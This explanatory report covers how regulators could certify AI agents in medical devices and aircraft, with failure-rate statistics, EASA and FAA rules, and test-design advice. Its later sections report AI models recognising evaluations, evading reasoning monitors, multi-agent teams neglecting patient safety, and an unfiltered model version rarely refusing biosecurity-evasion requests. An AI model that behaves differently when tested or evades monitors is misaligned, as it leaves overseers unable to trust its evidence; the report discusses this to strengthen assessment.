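An earlier Utah pilot uses Doctronic's AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. IT Brief UK instead reports that they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Reviewing 250 patients in total could leave some of the 192 drugs with no reviewed cases.

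Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. So in six or seven of every 100 cases, the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewing physician did not support. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but Utah's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review. These results are a good reason to keep physician review for now, since an agent working alone would have issued the renewals that physicians did not support.

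Both pilots operate outside device certification. Utah gives companies temporary rules for one to three years. It can relax its own law on who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law, and IT Brief UK reports uncertainty about which regulators have primary authority over such a system. Completing a pilot would give a company useful data for an FDA application, but not FDA authorisation.

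The stages reveal common errors much better than rare ones. If Nolla's AI made a serious mistake in one patient in 50, physicians would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If it made one in 1,000, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that none occurred among the first 500. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because most harm would be mild and a patient can stop the treatment. An infusion pump can do serious harm within minutes, so 100 or 500 patients would be far too few.

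The pump company could still use this idea by applying at the outset for approval of a pump with two modes. In each hospital, nurses would confirm every rate for the first few thousand recommendations, and the agent would start to set rates itself only if the nurses had rejected very few. Because the approval would already cover the second mode, switching to it would not count as a change of intended use. However, before any hospital had completed the confirmation stage, the authority would have to accept the risks of letting the agent set rates itself.

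## Aircraft: why approved models are kept fixed

The FDA can approve a plan for retraining a medical model before the retraining happens, but aviation authorities do not yet approve such plans. They are prepared to approve only models that stop learning before they enter service, and the maker has to verify every retrained version again.

### How consequences set the rigour

An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, its engineers ask what would happen if the function stopped or gave a wrong output, and put the worst credible result into one of five categories. For large passenger aircraft, the category limits how often the failure may occur. It also sets a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously the maker must develop the software and electronics.

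| Category | Typical worst effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |

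The last limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Authorities assumed that an aircraft has about 100 separate failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each such failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

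These numbers work well for parts that wear out. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they fail at the same moment. Authorities therefore rely on a program's DAL rather than asking for its failure rate. DO-178C, the software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, requires a maker to meet 26 objectives at DAL D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A.

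### Why a network does not fit

Suppose the maker writes part of the aircraft agent as ordinary software. One requirement is that it must never propose an airport whose longest runway is shorter than the aircraft's landing distance. A programmer writes a comparison that enforces this, and a tester checks it with runways shorter and longer than that distance. Engineers then link the requirement, the code and the test. From DAL C upwards, they also measure which code the tests executed. If no test reached a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

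If the maker trains a neural network to rank the airports, no single weight enforces the runway rule, so the engineers have nothing to link the requirement to. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

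People sometimes add that learned models are unpredictable. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in its description of working group *WG-114*. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, because a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. They are right about a small fixed network, but EUROCAE's phrase better describes a language-model agent that picks its words partly at random and calls tools whose answers vary.

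### EASA's levels of AI

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) sorted AI applications into four levels by how they divide authority between the person and the machine. At level 0, AI collects and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it supports a person who decides, as the aircraft agent does when it suggests where to divert. At level 2, the system decides or acts under human oversight, which fits the version of that agent that enters the new route into the flight computer. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention during the operation.

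A low AI level does not guarantee a low DAL. A collision-avoidance system only advises the pilots, but they have seconds to respond, and a wrong instruction could turn them towards the other aircraft. A low DAL is easier to justify for the advisory aircraft agent if the pilots have ten minutes to respond and can check the fuel themselves.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only up to DAL C, and only if the developer trained them offline by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. EASA also does not allow a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

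### Learning assurance

Because the usual trace from requirement to code is missing, EASA asks for evidence about the learning process, which it calls learning assurance. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

The maker of the network that ranks airports would first define the aircraft weights, winds and regions the model must handle, and show that its data covers them and is labeled correctly. If the records contained few winter flights to the far north, the maker would have to collect more data on such flights or exclude them from the operational design domain. During training, the maker would document each step so that an auditor could trace the finished model back to the raw data.

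The maker then tests the model on data it kept out of training. EASA also wants a quantified bound on how the model will perform on new inputs. One simple bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent test cases and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. If the model errs in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases and δ is 0.01, its true error rate is at most about 3.5 per cent. The bound holds only if real flights resemble the test cases, and it is nowhere near tight enough for rare failures, which testing alone cannot measure.

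Finally, the maker moves the model to the aircraft's computer and shows that it still behaves as it did on the training machines. A smaller processor may round numbers differently, which could reverse the order of two airports with nearly equal scores. The approval covers that fixed model on that hardware, and a change to either requires a new impact analysis.

A company that builds its agent on a supplier's language model would struggle with the first step, because suppliers rarely disclose all their training data. If the model were hosted remotely, the company would also fail the last step, because it could not show which version would run in flight or on what hardware.

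### Explanations and the pilots' role

EASA wants engineers and auditors to have enough insight into the model to find the cause of a fault, and pilots to have an explanation they can use in the time available. A pilot can check "Runway open, 900 kg more fuel on arrival" in seconds, but not a list of forty weighted factors. A language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, so the display should take its figures from the fuel and runway calculations, not from the model's text. EASA also expects the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

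EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A maker could test this by planting errors in a flight simulator session while the crew deals with an engine fault, just as the pump company would plant errors to test its nurses.

FOR-DEC AI, an existing product from Kairós Aeroespacial, is close to the advisory aircraft agent. It helps crews organise information and compare options, and Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a contest at EASA's September conference. Conference visitors voted on the medals, so reaching the final is not evidence that the system would pass certification.

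### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as aviation's response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They cover systems that assist people or work with them (levels 1 and 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to Ryan. The general rules will be of little use to an applicant until a further proposal applies them to particular fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for that proposal.

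EASA's technical guidance has moved faster. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. The consultation ended on 12 August. A concept paper only helps applicants and EASA discuss a project, so the draft does not mean that EASA is ready to approve level 3 systems. EASA also has not relaxed its position on learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as deliberately "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems".

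EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering standards body, are writing a joint standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to the slides in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C, and will leave out information security and human factors. An early ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the slides gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026, and expects a study of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

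A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, and developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning. It therefore seems to fall outside the first issue, even at DAL D, where a mistake would have only minor effects.

In the United States, the FAA has worked from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* set out principles for this approach, such as starting with low-risk uses and keeping existing methods wherever they work. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA objects to learning AI because it may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

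The most advanced publicly known project is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a heavier conventional calculation. Because it only advises the pilot, the FAA and Collins treated it as DAL D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The FAA gave the network no relief from its requirements for being only part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing procedures can certify learned functions. Cofer works for Collins, and the agreement covers only one harmless kind of advice, so it supports their conclusion only at the low end of the DAL scale.

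Progress in 2026 has been modest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published in June, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That month, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

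EASA worries that the joint standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objects that the standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they install. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the model meets them. Critics of an AI management certificate for carmakers make much the same objection, and the FAA is right to insist on it.

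### One retrained model

Suppose EASA has approved an altitude adviser like the one from Collins. After a year, airlines report that it recommends poor altitudes in strong polar winds. The maker adds polar flights to the training data and retrains the network on the ground, while every aircraft keeps using the old version. The maker then freezes the new weights and gives the file its own part number.

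The maker next has to classify the change. Under EU design rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. This use of "minor" is unrelated to the failure category of the same name. An approved design organisation can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. Major changes normally go to EASA.

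EASA's guidance on conventional software treats most code changes at DAL A or B as major, along with deep changes at DAL C. How that applies to a network is debatable, because retraining may alter every output without changing any code. The guidance makes an exception for changing a parameter within a range the maker has already verified, but nobody verifies a separate range for each weight. For the DAL D adviser, the maker could reasonably call the retraining minor if the inputs, purpose and operating limits stay the same. If the new version also recommended altitudes after an engine failure, the maker would have to repeat the hazard assessment, and the change would probably be major.

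Either way, the maker should repeat the full set of tests, as with a retrained end-to-end driving model. It also has to again compare the model's outputs on the training machines with those on the aircraft's computer. After approval, airlines install the new file and record which aircraft have it.

The right to approve minor changes is aviation's closest equivalent to the change plan used for medical devices. But EASA grants this right because it trusts the organisation's procedures, and it has not agreed pass marks for this network in advance. The maker could therefore judge its own retraining leniently, which is tolerable for an advisory system whose worst error wastes fuel.

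### A simpler function in reserve

Runtime assurance can make a learned function acceptable even when the evidence for the function itself is weak. A monitor compares the aircraft's state or the model's output with fixed limits. If either is about to cross a limit, a simpler function that engineers have verified by conventional means takes over.

Consider a learned controller that is descending at 15 m/s towards a minimum height. The monitor and the backup together need 3 seconds to react, and the backup then slows the descent by 2.5 m/s every second. It needs

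15 × 3 + 15² / (2 × 2.5) = 90 metres

to stop the descent, so it must take over at least 90 metres above the minimum. At 30 m/s it would need 270 metres. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the network. The drawback is that a generous margin also interrupts descents that would have been safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2025 that a strongly assured guard should compensate for a component that allows only weak assurance, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Established guidance on aircraft systems already allows this. If two independent parts must both fail before a catastrophe, the maker can develop one to DAL A and the other to a level as low as C. A learned part at DAL C would then be within the scope of the joint standard, even in a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. EASA may not agree, since it has refused to lower the level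 for a network inside a larger system. The two parts also have to be independent, because if the guard and the network read the same faulty altimeter, both will be wrong.

A different design checks the network's answers before flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied collision-avoidance systems whose correct advice is already stored in a table. One reduced version still takes more than 2 GB, while current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes of memory. The researchers trained a network to reproduce simplified open-source tables, compared its answers with every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a small separate table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

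The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. The combined system matched the original table at every grid point. It was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. This does not show that the table is right, or that the advice is correct between grid points. The method also needs a complete list of right answers, and nobody has one for diversions, where the best airport depends on weather, fuel, passenger illness and any other problems.

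### What the aircraft agent could do today

These judgements apply the current limits to five possible tasks. No authority has ruled on them.

| Task | Who decides | Approval in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a flight plan on the ground | Dispatcher, after independent checks | Possible |
| Recommend a cruising altitude with a small fixed network | Pilot | Possible at DAL D |
| Suggest a diversion airport | Pilot | Possible without a language model in the certified part |
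| Enter a new route into the flight computer | Agent, under the pilots' supervision | Unlikely without a strong guard |
| Fly the aircraft towards any goal the crew gives it | Agent | Not possible |

Ground planning is the easiest case because the agent is not part of the aircraft's design. EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if an independent check fully verifies its output. An airline could let a language-model agent draft a plan and have its existing software recalculate the fuel, weights and terrain clearance. Having a dispatcher read the plan and judge it plausible would not meet that condition.

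The company should split the diversion-advice agent into separate parts. Conventional software would reject airports that are too far away or have runways that are too short, and a small fixed network could rank the rest. A language model could still summarise weather reports on the ground, but the company would have no accepted method for showing that a summary used in the cockpit never omits a closed runway.

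Entering the route is harder, since a wrong waypoint near mountains could be catastrophic. A guard could check fuel and terrain, and the pilots would confirm the route. But the guard would accept a safe route to the wrong airport.

Open-ended control fails at the first step of certification, the hazard assessment, because engineers cannot list the ways in which "deal with the situation" might go wrong. They can assess the hazards of specific tasks such as "hold this altitude" or "land on this runway", which autopilots have done for decades with conventional software. Without a list of hazards, engineers also cannot set limits for a monitor, so the agent itself would need DAL A, and no authority has accepted a learned component at that level.

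### The price of slow correction

Models are kept fixed for strong reasons. Each aircraft flies with the version the maker tested, and every aircraft with the same part number has the same version, so finding a fault in one alerts the operators of all the others. After an accident, investigators can run the exact model again. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, investigators would first have to recover the state of the copy on that aircraft, and engineers would have to examine hundreds of other copies separately.

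Keeping an approved model fixed means that a known fault stays in service until the new version is ready. Suppose a fleet makes 2,500 flights a day and its adviser gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 flights, or once every 40 days. If a verified correction takes nine months, crews will meet the fault about seven times. A correction rushed out in a week would avoid nearly all of those cases. But suppose the rushed version has a one-in-ten chance of containing a new fault that appears once in 1,000 flights, and the maker needs a month to notice it. If present, the new fault would appear 75 times in that month, so the expected number is 7.5. The two policies are then about equally safe. If better automated tests halved the chance of a new fault, the quick release would be clearly safer.

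The case for slow release in aviation therefore depends on how well makers can test a retrained model, and slow release may stop being the right choice as testing improves. It is the better choice for now because an airline can switch off a faulty adviser and let pilots work as they did before. An airline could not do this with a learned function that the aircraft needed to fly.

Makers should also keep runway lengths, closures and fuel prices in a database rather than in the network's weights, so that fewer corrections need retraining. Airlines already load new navigation data every 28 days without a new design approval, because the maker has verified how the software handles any valid entry. An agent's remembered notes would be harder to treat this way, because an engineer can't set a valid range for a sentence as they can for a runway length.

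## Producing evidence that the agent is safe enough

Aviation authorities expect manufacturers to re-verify a retrained model before it flies, and regulators of cars and medical devices also want evidence before they approve a product. None has settled how much evidence an AI agent needs. Simple statistics give part of the answer, and the amount of evidence required quickly becomes large.

### From a claim to an argument

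Suppose the pump company wants approval for the version of its agent that advises the nurse. It starts with a testable claim that, on adult intensive care wards, at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's recommendations would harm the patient if the nurse followed it. Because this limit applies before the nurse's own check, the company cannot rely on alert nurses to make up for a weak model.

A claim of "99.9 per cent accuracy" would be much weaker evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. If 2 people in 1,000 had melanoma, a program that told everyone they were healthy would be just as accurate but would miss every case. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure, so a provider has to choose the metrics, the balance between them, the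 test data and the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave these choices to providers. The pump company would then have to justify its choices to the notified body, such as treating a needless rate increase as less serious than a missed fall in blood pressure.

The company next chooses the operational design domain. It might limit the agent to adults, five drugs and two makes of monitor, and have the pump switch the agent off in all other cases. A narrow domain leaves fewer situations to test, but the pump may not detect every case outside it. For example, the pump can read a drug's barcode but may not detect that a patient is pregnant.

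The company then needs two sets of scenarios. One is a random sample of recorded situations from hospitals that supplied no training data. The other covers rare hazards, such as a slipped sensor or a drug at double strength. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that developers keep libraries of such stress tests and update them as new threats appear. They also recommend attacks on the agent by a team that is organisationally independent of the developers.

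The company should not pool the two sets, because only the random sample reflects how often each situation occurs. If the agent gives harmful advice in 5 per cent of the slipped-sensor cases, and sensors slip in 1 per cent of real situations, this hazard alone adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, half of what the claim allows.

In the tests, the company could have clinicians judge each recommendation without knowing whether it came from the agent or a colleague. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between computers, and that providers supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders can repeat the tests. They also propose a statement of scope that lists interactions not yet tested. That list may be the most useful part of the file when an agent has many tools.

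The safety case must then connect the results to the claim, as it does in the approval file for an automated car. Trials that found no failures support the pump company's claim only if the sample resembles real wards, the clinicians would recognise a harmful rate, and the version tested is the version on sale. An assessor can challenge each assumption separately.

### How many clean trials

Suppose the agent gives no harmful advice in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

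(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a success rate of 99.9 per cent, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials in total, and with two, about 6,300. The company should set the number of trials in advance, as with the pass marks in a change plan.

To pass a test that allows no failures reliably, an agent has to be much better than the test is meant to show. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, an agent that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-trial test. It would have to fail only about once in 58,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. A company with a good agent would therefore do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

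The trials also have to be independent. If the company took 30 situations from each of 100 patients, and the agent always did equally well throughout one patient's stay, the company would effectively have only 100 trials. The upper limit would then be 3 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. The same problem arises if the company runs 100 scenarios 30 times each.

Testing cannot support claims about very rare failures. Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

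A separate safeguard can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful rate at most once in 1,000 cases, and an independent check misses at most one harmful rate in 1,000. Together they would let a harmful rate through in about one in a million cases. The company could support each figure with 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take three million. As with an aircraft's guard, the two must be independent, so the company has to test the check on the kinds of harmful rate that the agent produces.

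### When the model changes every week

If the company updates the agent every week and each update resets the trial count, it needs 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 trials a year. A computer could run that many simulations fairly easily. But if a clinician needs ten minutes to judge each recommendation, the company has to pay for 26,000 hours of work, or about 15 full-time clinicians.

The company can avoid much of this work by comparing versions. It runs the approved version and the new one on the same recorded situations, and asks clinicians to judge only the cases where the advice differs in a way that could matter. Where both versions recommend the same rate, the new one does no additional harm. This gives

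failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of approved version + h,

where h is the share of cases in which the new version gives harmful advice and the approved one does not.

Suppose the two versions differ in 240 of 30,000 independent situations, and clinicians find none of the new recommendations harmful. The upper limit on h is then 3/30,000, or 0.01 per cent. If the approved version had 3,000 clean trials, the limit for the new version is 0.11 per cent, just above the claimed 0.1 per cent. With about 3,400 clean trials at the start, the new version's limit would have stayed below 0.1 per cent. The combined limit holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, compared with 95 per cent for each part.

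The baseline should again be the approved version, not the previous week's. The method works badly for a new generation of the supplier's model, which may give different advice in thousands of cases. If it does, the company might as well repeat the original test.

Other evidence carries forward under different conditions.

| Old evidence | When it still counts after an update |
|---|---|
| Tests of the pump's dose limits | The limits run in separate software that the update cannot alter |
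| Clinicians' judgements of past recommendations | The new version gives the same advice in those cases |
| Trials of how well nurses catch errors | Errors are about as frequent and as easy to spot as before |
| Months of use on wards | The new version matches the old one on records from those months, and the patients have not changed |

The third row is easy to overlook. An improvement to the agent could invalidate the evidence about the nurses, because nurses, like drivers, may check a better model less carefully, and its remaining mistakes may be more plausible.

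### Twenty steps in a row

An agent usually has to complete several steps to finish one task. If it needs twenty steps and each succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, then with independent failures the whole task succeeds with probability

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. A company could thus have twenty good test reports for a product that fails one task in ten.

Failures are rarely independent, which can make the whole task more or less reliable. If the same difficult patients cause every step to fail, the failures overlap and the whole task could succeed up to 99.5 per cent of the time. But the 99.5 per cent for the last step may come from tests with correct inputs, while in use that step receives whatever the first nineteen produced. A small error in the patient's weight at step two could make every later calculation wrong, even though each step works as designed.

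The company could add checks between steps. If they corrected four out of five errors, each step would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole task about 98 per cent.

To reach 99.9 per cent for the whole task, each of the twenty independent steps would have to succeed 99.995 per cent of the time. Supporting that figure takes about 60,000 trials without a failure for each step, or 1.2 million in total, while testing the complete task takes 3,000. Testing the whole task therefore requires fewer trials and gives more convincing evidence for the main claim. Tests of single steps should be used to find out why something failed.

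### Teams of agents

Some products divide the work among several agents, which creates a further problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote code.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

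The teams gave up more safety than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor could not have predicted a team's result from the model's capability, tests of one agent or the team's result on another task.

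Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety, but the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. For the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model.

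Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and for one agent to serve as safety lead, with authority to change any file.

The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks had goals that no program could meet all at once. In a certified product, a clinical profile would set a minimum sensitivity, and an assessor would reject any program below it. The results therefore give little idea of how often certified teams would be unsafe, but they are a good reason not to approve a team based only on tests of its individual agents. If the pump company split its agent into one that calculates rates, one that watches for alarms and one that coordinates them, it would have to test all three together. The approved configuration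 should also list the agents, their roles and what each may change, because reassigning responsibilities could make the product less safe even if no model changed.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. That assumption is becoming harder to defend for language models. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

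A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well outside it, as most pilots who know an examiner is in the cockpit fly much the same afterwards. But the test results alone cannot show whether the model does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show about behaviour more generally.

If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, clean trials can provide much less evidence about normal use. If it recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 provide such evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every trial, the test sets no upper limit. The company cannot measure recognition just by counting how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra also recognised evaluations without saying so, according to Mowshowitz.

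Vehicle regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently under test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The EU now tests emissions on public roads as well. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so an assessor cannot rule this out by asking the company.

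The pump company could apply the same remedy by running the agent in shadow mode. The agent would receive live data on a real ward, but the pump would store its recommendations without showing them to the nurse. Because the inputs would be the same as in normal use, the agent would have far fewer clues that it was being tested. The company would still have to remove other clues, such as an unusual prompt or a missing tool. Shadow mode suits the advisory version well, but it is less useful for the version that sets the rate, because the patient responds to the nurse's decisions and nobody sees what the agent's own choices would have led to.

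A certificate based mainly on behavioural tests is therefore weaker for a language-model agent than for a brake or a small fixed network. The notified body could still rely fully on tests of the dose limits, because those limits hold whatever the model does. For the agent's choices within the limits, it should ask for evidence from shadow mode and approve only a narrow use at first. It should require a clean result in an obviously artificial test before considering the agent further, but should not treat that result as proof of safety.

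Monitoring can cover part of the remaining risk. OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. If the pump company ran a fixed copy of a supplier's model inside the pump, it would avoid unannounced updates but would probably lose this kind of monitoring and have to build its own.

### Who can check the evidence

An assessor of the pump agent has to understand infusion therapy, medical software, statistics and language models. Bisconti and Galisai argue that notified bodies need cross-training, because the evidence comes from both general AI standards and the sector's own rules. A medical specialist might accept 3,000 clean trials without asking whether they came from only 100 patients, while an AI specialist might not notice that the test included no patients with kidney failure.

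The EU's new designation codes are meant to match assessors to products. Recital 43 of the 2026 regulation explains that there are three kinds. The European Union uses AIP codes for the product law, AIB codes for biometric systems and AIH codes for the technology, and a notified body may assess only the types of system its designation covers. The pump's maker would look for these four:

| Code | What it covers | Why the pump needs it |
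|---|---|---|
| AIP 0111 | AI under medical device law | The pump is a medical device |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | The detector reads the patient's monitor |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models | The agent uses a language model |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies, including agentic AI | The agent plans and calls tools |

The codes make it easier to find a suitable body, but they are fairly broad. AIH 0401 covers agents along with any other emerging technology that has no code of its own, so a body could qualify for it through experience with something quite different. The pump company should ask which agents the assessors have examined and whether they can run tests themselves. Cars, aircraft and machinery have no AIP code, because the list covers only the product laws in Section A. Their authorities will have to find or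 train AI specialists without this system.

Testing and certification are also accredited separately. According to the CEN and CENELEC technical report on conformity assessment, laboratories work under ISO/IEC 17025, while bodies that certify products work under ISO/IEC 17065, the report's preferred standard for outside assessment of high-risk AI. A notified body without its own AI laboratory could hire one to repeat the company's trials, but it would still need enough expertise to judge whether they were the right trials.

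SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how outside testers can help find weaknesses in an agent's safeguards. The biosecurity organisation tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. One early version, without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed this weakness. A notified body should likewise test the pump's safeguards individually as well as together.

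SecureBio received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model was released. That can be enough time for specialists who already have their benchmarks to run a focused test for one kind of misuse, but it would not be enough to examine a medical device file. If the product changes halfway through an assessment, the assessor also has to establish which earlier results still apply.

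It is unclear whether there will be enough qualified assessors. The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 regulation that national assessment frameworks were late, but it gave no figures for qualified bodies, their staff or their waiting times. Existing notified bodies must apply for designation by a deadline only about six months before the high-risk rules start. The regulation lets them reuse documents from their current designations, and lets some make a single application under both the AI Act and the sector law. This should save time, but it does not increase the number of people who understand agents.

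Updates could require more assessors than first approvals do. As a rough illustration, suppose 600 products need assessment in one year and each takes an AI specialist 40 working days. If each specialist works 200 days a year, that requires 120 specialists. If every product were also updated weekly and assessors spent two days on each update, they would need another 312. The number needed for updates depends heavily on how many a maker can release under a plan that the assessor has already examined.

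## Keeping the approval valid after deployment

Assessors examine a product only when its maker submits something for assessment. Between assessments, the maker has to check whether the evidence behind the approval still describes the product in use.

### From an alarm to a correction

The pump company's approval depends on the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 of the advisory agent's recommendations would harm the patient. The company cannot measure this rate directly on the wards, because nurses reject many of the bad recommendations. It needs indirect indicators, such as the share of recommendations that nurses reject, the number of dangerous falls in blood pressure that the detector missed, and how often a sensor slips.

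Each indicator needs an alarm level. Suppose nurses normally reject 4 per cent of recommendations and all the pumps together make 5,000 a week. The company would expect 200 rejections, with a standard deviation of

√(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14.

It could set a first alarm at 228 rejections, two standard deviations above the average, and a second at 242, three above. If it checked 20 indicators every week, chance alone would set off the first alarm about 24 times a year and the second once or twice. An engineer could look into a first alarm during normal working hours, while a second would justify restricting the agent.

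A low rejection rate should also trigger an alarm. If the rate fell to 1 per cent, the agent might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped checking. The company could find out which by asking clinicians to review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

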